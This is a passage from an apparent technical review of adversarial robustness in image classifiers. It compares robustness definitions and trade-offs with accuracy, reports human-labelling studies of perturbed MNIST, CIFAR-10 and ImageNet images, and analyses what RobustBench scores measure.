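At λ = 1, the usual objective, all these thresholds tie. At λ = 2, the correct threshold scores 0.40, while the thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 each score 0.30.

They tested this on 100,000 artificial points spread over two squares, with a gap of 2 between them. One class had a probability of 0.7 in each square, so the lowest possible error was 30%. Linear classifiers trained with L∞ perturbations of up to 1 reached that error. With larger perturbations, which could cross the middle of the gap, the error could rise above 30% if λ was large. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) shows that for some distributions where the classes are separated and each input's label is certain, a slightly too large radius makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs.

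The theorem doesn't establish what causes the lost accuracy on real images. Suggala and colleagues thought CIFAR-10 probably fails the margin condition at an L∞ radius of 0.1, based on the study in which Sharif and colleagues asked people to label perturbed photographs. They were unsure whether the benchmarks meet the condition at the radii researchers normally use. The distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured can't resolve this, because they are only upper bounds on the distance to the true boundary.

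### Conflicts with other causes

A conflict can also arise when some features predict the label well but are easy to alter. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a dataset much like the earlier one with a single reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones, but its first feature is less reliable. The label y is +1 or −1, and the first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature equals ηy plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves each weak feature by 0.06 reverses the average, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on it falls below 1%.

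Their theorem covers every classifier. If the first feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an attack of at least 2η is at most

δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. These limits hold even with unlimited data. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

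As with the earlier dataset, whether the classifier is wrong depends on what counts as the true class. If the true class is the most probable one, the Bayes-optimal classifier has an error-region risk of zero, and the conflict comes from the definition. If it is the class that people assign from the first feature alone, the classifier makes real mistakes. Suggala's theorem doesn't apply in the second case because the reference classifier isn't Bayes-optimal. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms of their objective then favor different classifiers, with λ determining the balance.

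Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the second case may be closer to practice. People score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, making a model respond only to what people see would reduce its accuracy on the recorded labels, even if robustness were carefully defined.

Limited data and restricted models can produce fragile classifiers even when the most accurate classifier is robust. Suggala and colleagues give an example in which only a few features differ between two classes and the rest are noise. If the classes are six standard deviations apart in the useful features and another 10,000 features are noise, the Bayes-optimal classifier ignores the noise and is wrong on 0.13% of inputs. A classifier that also gives each noise feature a weight of 0.01, against useful weights with a combined length of 3, is wrong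 on 0.22%. Moving each noise feature by 0.18 standard deviations changes its prediction on nearly every input, while the Bayes-optimal prediction stays the same.

Accuracy and robustness increase together here, but ordinary test-set accuracy would hardly show the difference. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had described a similar effect for linear classifiers. If the data barely vary in some direction, tilting the boundary towards it makes adversarial examples much stronger with almost no effect on accuracy. In one of their calculations, where the data's spread in that direction is a thousandth of its spread in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers. They distinguish such avoidable adversarial examples from those that come with a gain in accuracy.

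Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they trained on few examples, particularly on MNIST, but reduced it when they used the whole dataset. Analyses that assume unlimited data can't describe this whole pattern. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) instead lets the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion, so data remain limited relative to the size of the problem.

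### The price of each definition

Calculating the prediction-change risk requires no labels, and calculating the corrupted-instance risk requires only the label of x. The error-region and label-preserving risks require the true class throughout the ball. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that when inputs are bit strings, a learner that can query the true class of any string could calculate the error-region risk by checking every string in the ball. With real-valued inputs, the ball contains infinitely many points, so in general it is unclear how to evaluate even the corrupted-instance risk exactly.

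The definitions that are easier to evaluate can count correct answers as errors. Parity is an extreme example. The class depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, so flipping any bit in the set changes the class. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the true function then has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, the worst possible, against an attacker who can flip a single bit.

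They can also miss real errors. If all the data in the threshold example lay between 0 and 0.45, a model that always outputs 0 would have a corrupted-instance risk of 0. Yet an attacker could push any input above 0.4 past 0.5, where the model is wrong, so its error-region risk would be 11%. Diochnos and colleagues find a much larger gap for rules of the form "output 1 if all of these bits are 1". Suppose the true rule uses 5 bits, and a model has learned a rule that uses those 5 and 95 unnecessary ones. In a random string, about 50 of the model's bits are 0, so changing its output usually takes about 50 flips. But setting the true rule's 5 bits to 1 takes 2.5 flips on average, and the true class is then 1 while the model still outputs 0. The model therefore looks about 20 times as robust by the prediction-change definition as by the error-region definition.

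Knowing the true class for the training data isn't always enough to learn a model with a low error-region risk. Suppose the true class equals either the first or the second bit of the input, and those two bits are always equal in the data. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so no amount of it can show which is correct. Flipping one of the bits makes the rules disagree, so any model the learner chooses has an error-region risk of at least one half under one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for nearly every class of rules on bit strings when the data can have any distribution. A learner that can obtain true labels for inputs outside the data can avoid this problem, and for images that means asking people to label perturbed pictures.

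Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, tried to avoid the need for those labels. They propose comparing the model's predicted probabilities at x′ with the true class probabilities at x′, which is a probabilistic version of the error-region risk. They call it the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. Minimising it directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the input, and their estimates were too noisy to use. So they bounded it:

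|R_usual − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R_usual + C.

R_usual compares the model's probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x. C is the average, over all inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities inside the ball. The bound holds for any metric between probability distributions.

The threshold example shows how loose the bound can be. If the distance is 0 when two answers agree and 1 when they don't, C is 0.20 and R_usual is the corrupted-instance risk. The thresholds 0.50 and 0.52 both have a usual risk of 0.20, so the bound only places their error-region risks between 0 and 0.40. The actual error-region risks are 0 for the threshold 0.50 and 0.22 for 0.52.

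The lower bound is more useful as a warning. If R_usual falls below C, the model must be getting some perturbed inputs wrong, since even the true probabilities would score C. In an artificial problem where C was about 0.12, Pang and colleagues saw SCORE start to rise once the usual risk fell to that level, even as the usual risk kept falling. For real images, C is unknown. Their practical method keeps the usual objective, with labels copied from x, and measures the difference in probabilities by squared error. Its models ranked at the top of RobustBench in 2022, but that benchmark also copies labels, so the ranking doesn't show whether the models correctly handle perturbations that change the true class.

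### When a growing perturbation stops being adversarial

Researchers had often created adversarial examples by increasing ε until the classifier was wrong on 99% of the data. Tanay and Griffin accepted this method for very small ε, but asked how large ε can get before the results should no longer count as adversarial. The limit could be where the images start to look like members of the other class, or where people can first see the perturbation.

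They illustrate the problem with 100×100-pixel images. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. The usual attack changes an image in the direction that most affects the classifier's answer, which turns the right half from black to grey and then to white. The final image is an ordinary member of the white class, and the classifier labels it correctly. With a large enough ε, it would still count as an adversarial example under the corrupted-instance definition.

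Their own criterion for linear classifiers uses the reflection of each input across the classifier's boundary, which is the nearest point with the opposite score. The classifier has no adversarial examples if reflection maps each class exactly onto the other. In the threshold example, the reflection of x is 2t − x. With t = 0.5, reflection swaps the two classes. With t = 0.52, the reflection of 0.53 is 0.51, which the classifier puts in class 0 although it belongs to class 1.

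The criterion makes visibility irrelevant, but it is too strict. If the data ran from 0 to 2 and the true boundary stayed at 0.5, the reflection of 1.8 would be −0.8, which belongs to neither class. The perfect classifier would have adversarial examples only because one class is wider than the other.

Under the label-preserving definition, a perturbation, visible or not, stops being adversarial when it changes the true class. The corrupted-instance definition has no such limit. In the uniform example, the perfect classifier's risk under this definition is 2ε, which is higher than the risk of a classifier that always answers 0 once ε exceeds 0.25. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case for bit strings, where the ball covers the whole space. A constant function then minimises the corrupted-instance risk, while only the true function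 minimises the error-region risk.

A very large ball makes the error-region risk uninformative in a different way. If the attacker can reach every possible input, a model that misclassifies even one input has a risk of 1, the same as a model that is always wrong.

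## Images inside the ball that people assign to another class

The usual robust error doesn't penalise a model for keeping its answer when a perturbation changes the true class. This matters little unless some perturbations change the class at the radii researchers use. To test this on MNIST, researchers have built perturbed images and asked people what they saw.

### Errors of invariance

An invariance-based adversarial example for a correctly classified input x is an input x′ for which

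f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) is a class other than O(x), and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

As with ε*(x), the garbage class doesn't count. If the label-preservation assumption holds at radius ε, no such example exists within that radius.

Jacobsen and three co-authors introduced the idea at a conference in 2019 without any limit on distance. They required the true class to change while the model's output at some intermediate layer stayed the same. Tramèr and colleagues consider only the model's final answer, so they added the limit ε. Without it, the search would be trivial, because an attacker given an 8 could submit any ordinary digit that the model mistakes for an 8.

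*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) appeared between these two papers and has the same five authors as the later one. It begins with an artificial problem in 500 dimensions, where an input's class depends on whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3 around the same centre. The classifier in this example ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates and compares the length of the rest with a threshold. It is almost always right on random points, because 10 coordinates usually contribute only about 2% of the squared length.

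An attacker can start from a point on the inner sphere and enlarge the coordinates that the classifier ignores until the point reaches the outer sphere. This changes the true class but not the classifier's answer. From a typical inner point it takes an L2 change of about 0.70, more than twice the gap between the spheres. From the outer sphere, the attacker can shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the others to keep the point on that sphere, which changes the classifier's answer but not the true class. If every attacked point must end up on one of the two spheres, neither attack works from the other starting sphere. Someone who tested only for unwanted changes of answer would therefore wrongly conclude that the inner sphere was safe.

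Their second example is a classifier that first rounds every MNIST pixel to black or white. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of less than 0.5 rarely affects what the rest of the network receives, and the model is extremely robust under L∞. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by drawing the extra strokes in grey pixels with a value of 0.4, a person can see the 4, while the rounding step erases the new strokes and the rest of the network receives the original 1.

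### Building another digit

The attack on MNIST never consults a model. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers wanted one set of altered digits on which they could test every model. They looked for the smallest change that turns a test digit into a different one, using real digits of other classes as a guide. The L0 version works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, for example an 8, and all the training digits with other labels, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
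2. Rotate these digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%, on the assumption that none of this changes what digit they show.
3. Choose the result that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example, it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model of digits to score how plausible each result is as a member of the new class.

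The published example has three clusters, which give eight candidates. Only one is needed to make the 8 look like a 3, while another just adds pixels to the bottom of the 3. Leaving out unnecessary clusters halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from the originals in a mean of 25.9 out of 784 pixels, fewer than the about 35 in the hand-edited digits that misled people in the study by Sharif and colleagues.

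The L∞ version is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. It chooses a promising target class (always a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1), finds the closest aligned digit of that class, and moves every pixel towards it by up to ε. The result can look odd because, at ε = 0.3, a new stroke can only reach a value of 0.3, and an old stroke that should disappear can only fade to 0.7. This is presumably why a 1 is a convenient starting point, since turning it into a 7 or a 4 mostly means adding strokes.

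### What people saw

Tramèr and colleagues generated 100 altered digits with the L0 attack and 100 with the L∞ attack at each of two radii. One of them also edited 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the perturbation limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of an image's raters chose the same new digit. The table gives the published success rates.

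| Attack | Images that changed label |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The first two rates are probably a little too high for the 70% rule. In the text, Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 of the L0 images changed label, 34 kept it and 18 produced no consensus, but these add up to 107 and there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 changes, which brings the total to 100, and only 14 changes for L∞ at 0.3, although their table also lists 55% and 21%. The most likely explanation is that the higher figures count every image whose most common answer was a new digit. Both papers use this looser rule to select images for testing models.

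The label of any single image is also uncertain. Forty people each judged 50 altered digits, for a total of 2,000 judgements. If these were spread evenly over the 300 automated images and the hand-made ones, each image received fewer than seven. But people almost never disagreed about unaltered digits, so careless answers can't explain a rate of 88%.

The success rates of the automated attacks are best read as lower bounds, because a failed attempt doesn't show that the ball contains only one class. At 0.4, a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program. Each success puts an upper limit on the distance to the true boundary. Even on the stricter count, ε*(x) is at most 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, for 14 of 100 randomly chosen test digits. The assumption that the true class stays the same throughout the ball is therefore false for more than a few unusual MNIST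 digits.

Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the success rate of the hand-made images from 26% to 88%. One plausible reason is that old and new strokes are much closer in brightness at 0.4, where their values are 0.6 and 0.4. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, which is another reason one radius doesn't suit every image.

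### Which models followed the change

Models then classified the images whose label people had changed, and the table shows how often their answers matched the new labels. A model that always gives the original label scores zero. The table also lists each model's ordinary robust accuracy. The L0 attack here may change up to 25 pixels.

| Model | Robust accuracy, L0 | Agreement with people, L0 | Robust accuracy, L∞ at 0.3 | Agreement with people, L∞ at 0.3 |
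|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| L0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ at 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 at 2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

L0 Sparse is a defence against changes to a few pixels. ABS (Analysis by Synthesis) models what digits of each class look like, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels to black or white. All six models agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

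On the L∞ images, the two models with high robust accuracy never gave the new label, while the undefended model gave it a third of the time. These percentages come from very few images. All the rates at 0.3 are consistent with a set of 21, so 33% means seven images and 5% means one. The adversarially trained model missed all seven images that the undefended model got right. If each model were equally likely to be the correct one whenever they differed, the same model would be correct on all seven only one time in 64. This is reasonable evidence that the models differ, but it gives little information about the size of the difference.

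At a radius of 0.4, where more images changed people's labels, the undefended model matched people's new labels on 51%, Binary-ABS on 8%, and the model trained at 0.3 on 16%. Scores are higher at the larger radius because perturbing an image beyond the point where people change their label makes the new class easier for a model to detect. The images with smaller perturbations are therefore the harder test.

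The undefended model did poorly here, missing two thirds of the changes at 0.3. In the 2019 version of the experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues report 0% agreement on the L∞ images for their undefended baseline and for every defended model except the one trained under L2, which got a single image right. The baseline scored 54% on the L0 images, compared with 80% a year later, while the defended models' L0 scores were identical in both papers, so Tramèr and colleagues probably used a different undefended network. The scores of ABS and L0 Sparse on the L∞ images also rose, so something else must have changed. How much robust training appears to hurt performance depends partly on which undefended network it is compared with.

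The table also does not show a strict trade-off between robustness and agreement with people. Binary-ABS has the highest robust accuracy under L0, but it agreed with people more often than two of the less robust models did. The six models also differ in design, which could affect agreement just as much as robustness.

### Increasing the training radius

Tramèr and colleagues ran a cleaner test by adversarially training the same MNIST network with L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, varying only the radius. As the radius grew, the networks agreed with people less often on the images with a changed label. The same happened under L0, where they trained with limits on the L1 norm as a substitute. Raising that limit from 5 to 10 and then 15 increased robust accuracy against 25-pixel attacks from 41% to 59% and then 65%, while agreement with people fell.

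Ordinary robustness stopped close to the training radius. A network trained at 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at 0.3 but 7% at 0.4, and one trained at 0.2 had 6% at 0.3. Excessive invariance extended further: the network trained at 0.2 had almost no ordinary robustness at 0.3 and 0.4, yet it missed more of the changed labels at those distances than an undefended network did. Even training at a radius below 0.1 made excessive invariance worse.

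This last result suggests that choosing a small enough ball may not solve the problem. At a radius of 0.1, an attacker can only add strokes with a value of 0.1 and fade existing ones to 0.9, so it is hard to see how a clear digit could become another. The labels copied during training were therefore presumably almost all correct. Yet the network seems to have learned to discount faint strokes in general, including some that people could read. A safe radius keeps wrong labels out of the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will respond to a real change of class outside the ball.

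Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training for robustness within such balls may be "inherently futile" for achieving robustness against arbitrary adversarial examples. A few dozen altered MNIST digits can't support a conclusion that broad. However, the trend appears under two norms, and the networks compared differ only in how they were trained.

### Why test accuracy stayed high

All of these models labelled about 99% of ordinary digits correctly, even though they miss such obvious changes. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with the same invented dataset they used for their proof about the Bayes-optimal classifier. That proof fails, but their other result about the dataset holds and requires only two features.

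Let the true class z be +1 or −1, each half the time. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and people label an input by the sign of x₁. The second feature, x₂, equals z with probability

(1 + 1/k)/2

and −z otherwise. In the world at large, k is big. With k = 100, x₂ matches the true class 50.5% of the time, which makes it nearly useless. But people who assemble a dataset clean it up by removing unusual examples, and this can strengthen accidental patterns. Suppose that in the cleaned data k is only 1.02. Then x₂ matches the true class 99% of the time.

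Now train a model to be robust under L∞ at a radius of 0.99. A model that relies on x₁ fails completely, because x₁ is ½ or −½ and an attacker needs a change of just over 0.5 to reverse its sign. A model that relies on x₂ succeeds on 99% of the data, because x₂ is 1 or −1 and a change of 0.99 can't take it past zero. The training objective therefore favours the second model. (The full version includes a little label noise, which the published proof overlooks and which lowers the 99% slightly.)

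The true class is stable only for changes smaller than 0.5, so the second model keeps its answer well past the point where it should change it. If an attacker reverses x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, the model misclassifies every input it had classified correctly. Yet on cleaned test data, its ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy are both 99%. Neither score reveals the fault, because both are measured against labels from data in which x₁ and x₂ nearly always agree, and more test data from the same source wouldn't reveal it either. On uncleaned data, the model would be wrong on 49.5% of inputs even without an attack.

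Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an overly robust feature. They suggest the number of pixels above 0.5 as a possible example from MNIST. In handwriting generally, this number is presumably a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8. Among MNIST's centred and straightened digits, it predicts an 8 fairly well, and it survives L∞ changes of 0.4 because ink reduced from 1 to 0.6 is still above 0.5. Nobody showed that the trained networks use this feature, but some such feature must exist, because models achieve high robust accuracy on unseen MNIST digits at radii where people's labels change.

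For a model to become overly robust, its training data must also have gaps between the classes. MNIST has such gaps. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two training digits with different labels were 0.737 apart under L∞. The images that would reveal the excessive robustness lie in those gaps, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset collected in the same way might not contain them.

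If cleaning the data causes the problem, making the data more varied should reduce it. In the invented dataset, replacing x₂ with random values would force a model to rely on x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent on MNIST. During training, an attacker rotated and shifted each digit slightly, then added the worst L∞ perturbation it could find. It tried ten random placements per digit and kept the most damaging result.

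High robust accuracy now became harder to reach as the radius grew, as it should if the task includes digits whose copied labels are wrong. Above a certain radius, training had to start from a network already trained at 0.2. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the L∞ images at 0.4, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network. The test was also favourable, because the attack had used rotated and shifted digits to build its images.

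A similar fault can arise without images or norms. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) concerns neural networks that learn to carry out algorithms on graphs (points joined by lines). To teach such a network to ignore irrelevant material, trainers attach extra pieces to a graph in ways that never change the answer. The network can satisfy this training by responding less to anything attached, including pieces that do change the answer, for instance because they join the graph at more than one place. Here an algorithm can compute the true answer, so a fair test can include attachments that are certain to change it. The paper proposes training on such cases too, but does not test this.

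### Photographs that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because no other image dataset had models with substantial robustness. They expected the same errors on photographs once models there became robust enough, and they thought some CIFAR-10 defences might already make them. Two of those defences aimed for robustness within an L∞ radius of 32/255, although Tsipras and colleagues had shown that changes of that size can gradually turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Tsipras and colleagues made these images using a model that was robust only to very small changes, and Tramèr and colleagues suggested that this might be an efficient way to generate images with a changed class automatically, without searching a dataset for similar ones.

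Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (ANN stands for artificial neural network), used this method on ImageNet photographs to study human vision. They took pictures from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and ran PGD against a guide network. In one experiment they pushed the guide's output away from the correct class, and in another they pushed it towards a chosen class among the other eight. They used four guides with the same architecture. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially with L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10.

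The study's 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of nine classes. With the guide trained at a radius of 3 and changes with an L2 norm of 30, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes were designed to produce a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

The size of the change can't explain why people assign these images to another class. Random changes with a norm of up to 30 don't stop people recognising the pictures. Changes of that size made with the ordinary network easily fooled networks but had hardly any effect on people. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, up to the same norm, didn't lead more people to name that class. Very few of the possible directions of change alter what people see in a photograph, and a robust network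 could find some of them.

The effect also held for originals that weren't specially chosen. People named the target class 55% of the time when the researchers started from assorted photographs from the internet and social media. Starting from pure noise gave 70%, although for some target classes the resulting pictures often looked unconvincing. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference, so short viewing times don't explain the results.

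The 90% figure probably overstates how many images had changed class. Raters couldn't answer "none of these", and some may have guessed when an image was unclear. The 60% figure is harder to explain by guessing, because guesses would have been spread over nine classes. But it is an average over answers, and some images had as few as two raters, so it doesn't show how many images would pass the 70% test that Tramèr and colleagues used.

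A norm of 30 is large by the standards of ImageNet benchmarks. Spread evenly over the picture, it moves every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, five times the usual limit. It is also ten times the radius at which Gaziv and colleagues trained their best guide. They call it low because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart and the largest possible distance is about 388. With their best guide, the effect on people's choice of target passed 10% only at a norm of about 9, and the usual ball allows at most 6.1. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the ball in current ImageNet benchmarks contains pictures that people would relabel, but it doesn't rule this out, since a guide that resembled human vision more closely might find smaller changes that have this effect.

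These results need not contradict those from MNIST, where robust training made models less responsive to changes that people noticed. The pictures here aren't invariance-based adversarial examples for the robust model that guided the search, because that model's answer changes too. The robust model was better than an ordinary one at finding changes that people notice, and changes had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as they shifted a similar robust network's.

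The likely explanation is how large the training radius is relative to the distance to the true boundary. A radius of 3 is small compared with the changes that people respond to in these photographs, so training can make a network ignore meaningless patterns without making it ignore a new animal. On MNIST, a ball of radius 0.3 already includes images of other digits. An ImageNet model that was robust at a radius of 30 would have to give the original label to most of the pictures that people relabelled. An intermediate radius may work best, since the guide trained at 1 was much less effective than the one trained at 3, and the one trained at 10 needed slightly larger changes. This explanation fits less well for robust training on MNIST at radii below 0.1.

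### Brains, disagreements and robust models

Several later studies compare robust networks with the brain instead of with people's answers. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used electrodes to record from the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques, an area late in the visual pathway that supports object recognition. They fitted a robust network to the recordings overnight and used it to design image changes that should excite one recording site without affecting its neighbours.

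In one set of seven sites, the average responses of three targeted sites rose by 3.5 to 5.4 times the standard deviation of their normal responses. One of them, which normally fired 54 to 294 times a second, averaged 514. The changes to the pictures were nearly invisible. But the monkeys weren't asked to name anything, and the researchers suggest that many different states of this area may correspond to much the same percept. So a large neural response to a small perturbation is no evidence that the picture has changed class.

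Two other studies favour robust networks as models of the brain. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment*, an ordinary network and a robust one predicted macaque responses to natural pictures almost equally well, but pictures designed with the robust one controlled the neurons' firing much more precisely. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using existing human brain scans and changes too small for people to notice. It notes that the effect of such targeted noise on real brain responses is unknown.

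People sometimes disagree about images near the boundary between two classes. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits that either left a classifier undecided between two answers or made two classifiers disagree. They collected 116,715 usable judgements from 246 people on 19,943 images, or about six per image. People disagreed about more than half of the images. Training a network on these answers as well as on ordinary MNIST digits raised the correlation between its uncertainty and people's from 0.08 to 0.74. Further training on one person's answers made the network slightly better at predicting that person's answers.

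These digits weren't generated from test images or kept within a distance limit, so we can't use them to estimate how often an epsilon-ball contains such digits. They do show that a network can learn where people become unsure of the label if it is trained on their answers for digits in that region. MNIST provides few such answers, since everybody reads almost all of its digits the same way.

The most direct recent test of robust ImageNet models is less favorable to them than the work on brains. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four models that had been among the best at resisting L∞ changes of 4/255. For each pair of models, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two models confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between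 the two labels, with ten people judging each of 1,008 pictures.

Each of the four models agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

The 50% figure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The two models compared on each picture gave opposite answers, so each human answer matched exactly one of them, and the average over all four models had to be about 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one model was much closer to people than the others, but it didn't. Reznik and colleagues found by simulation that a model with human-like judgements would have scored about 86%, even on pictures designed to make it disagree with another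 model.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures may still be unusually hard for this kind of model, because they were found by searching for weaknesses in four similar models.

None of the pictures had to lie near a real photograph, so a model could get them wrong without losing robust accuracy. Adversarial training had directly constrained these models' answers only within 4/255 of their training photographs. Among the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate one.

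## What robustness benchmarks and certificates measure

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy. The top network on its CIFAR-10 list, from a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images. AutoAttack then finds perturbations of at most 8/255 that change the network's prediction from the recorded label on another 1,997. The remaining 7,371 images give it a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

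Croce and colleagues rely on budgets from earlier work to keep the true label the same, so scoring doesn't require anyone to look at the 1,997 altered images. Their own safeguards instead address the risk that an attack is too weak to find a model's errors. They exclude models that have zero gradients, give random answers, or solve an optimization problem for each input, because such models can defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. They also invite outside researchers to try other attacks, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved as the "best known" figure.

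These rules make it harder for a fragile model to get a high score, but they don't help with an attack that succeeds by changing the true class. A new attack that changed more images of horses into images of deer would lower the best known estimate of a model's robust accuracy and look like a more accurate evaluation.

### Where the leaderboards stand

The best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.56% in March 2021. In April 2026, the model from Bartoldson and colleagues still led RobustBench at 73.71%. *VanillaBench* counted 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboards in July 2026, none newer than 2024.

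The second-placed CIFAR-10 model shows why the best known figure matters. It is the record model with an added step, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but MeanSparse interferes with the gradients that attacks follow. An attack that used a smooth substitute for MeanSparse reduced the model's accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model whose accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25% in the same way.

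The highest AutoAttack score for ImageNet in *VanillaBench* is 62.12%, at a radius of 4/255. This model also uses MeanSparse, so a better attack may well lower its score too. It classifies only 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. More than half of its robust error therefore comes from images that it gets wrong without an attack, compared with about a quarter for the CIFAR-10 record model.

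### People look at the failures

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how many of their model's failures were reasonable. Three members of their research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 images that the model got wrong. Each rater chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can read images, served as a fourth rater. The three people later labelled the clean versions too.

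An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. About 280 of these (39%) were classed as deceptive because the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. Many of the deceptive images plainly show an animal of another class, with features that are absent from the clean photograph. The other invalid images are ambiguous and don't clearly show anything.

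The deceptive images are the most direct evidence against the assumption that small perturbations preserve the true class of CIFAR-10 images. On these images, the model gives the same label as most of the raters, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

Bartoldson and colleagues then recalculated the model's score without the 727 invalid images and estimated how well people would do on the same attacked images. An average rater gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 images the model got wrong. Nobody labelled attacked versions of the other 7,371 images, so the researchers assumed that people would get all of those right.

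| Score | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 7,371 / 10,000 | the model on all images |
| 79.49% | 7,371 / 9,273 | the model on valid images |
| 90.46% | (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 | an average person on all images |
| 96.46% | (7,371 + 1,574) / 9,273 | an average person on valid images |

Human error was 9.5%, while 7.3% of images were invalid. The figures differ because people sometimes mislabel an image that others can read, and sometimes guess the original label of an image that is invalid under the rule. An average rater disagreed with the original label on 954 images, of which about 626 were invalid and 328 were valid. Human error therefore doesn't measure the share of images that the attack ruined, although Bartoldson and colleagues describe that share as roughly 10%.

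### How far to trust the counts

The raters would have made around 300 to 400 of their 954 errors without any perturbation. They were right about 64% of the attacked images, and Bartoldson and colleagues report that this was 25% lower than on the clean versions. Accuracy on the clean images was therefore about 89% if they mean percentage points, or 85% if they mean a proportion. Errors on clean images aren't surprising, since the images are tiny and the model misclassified a quarter of them even without the attack.

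The 727 invalid images may include photographs that were unreadable or wrongly labelled from the start, because the rule used only the answers for attacked versions. Such images are faults in the benchmark, but they aren't examples of a perturbation changing the class, so the figure of 7.3% could be too high.

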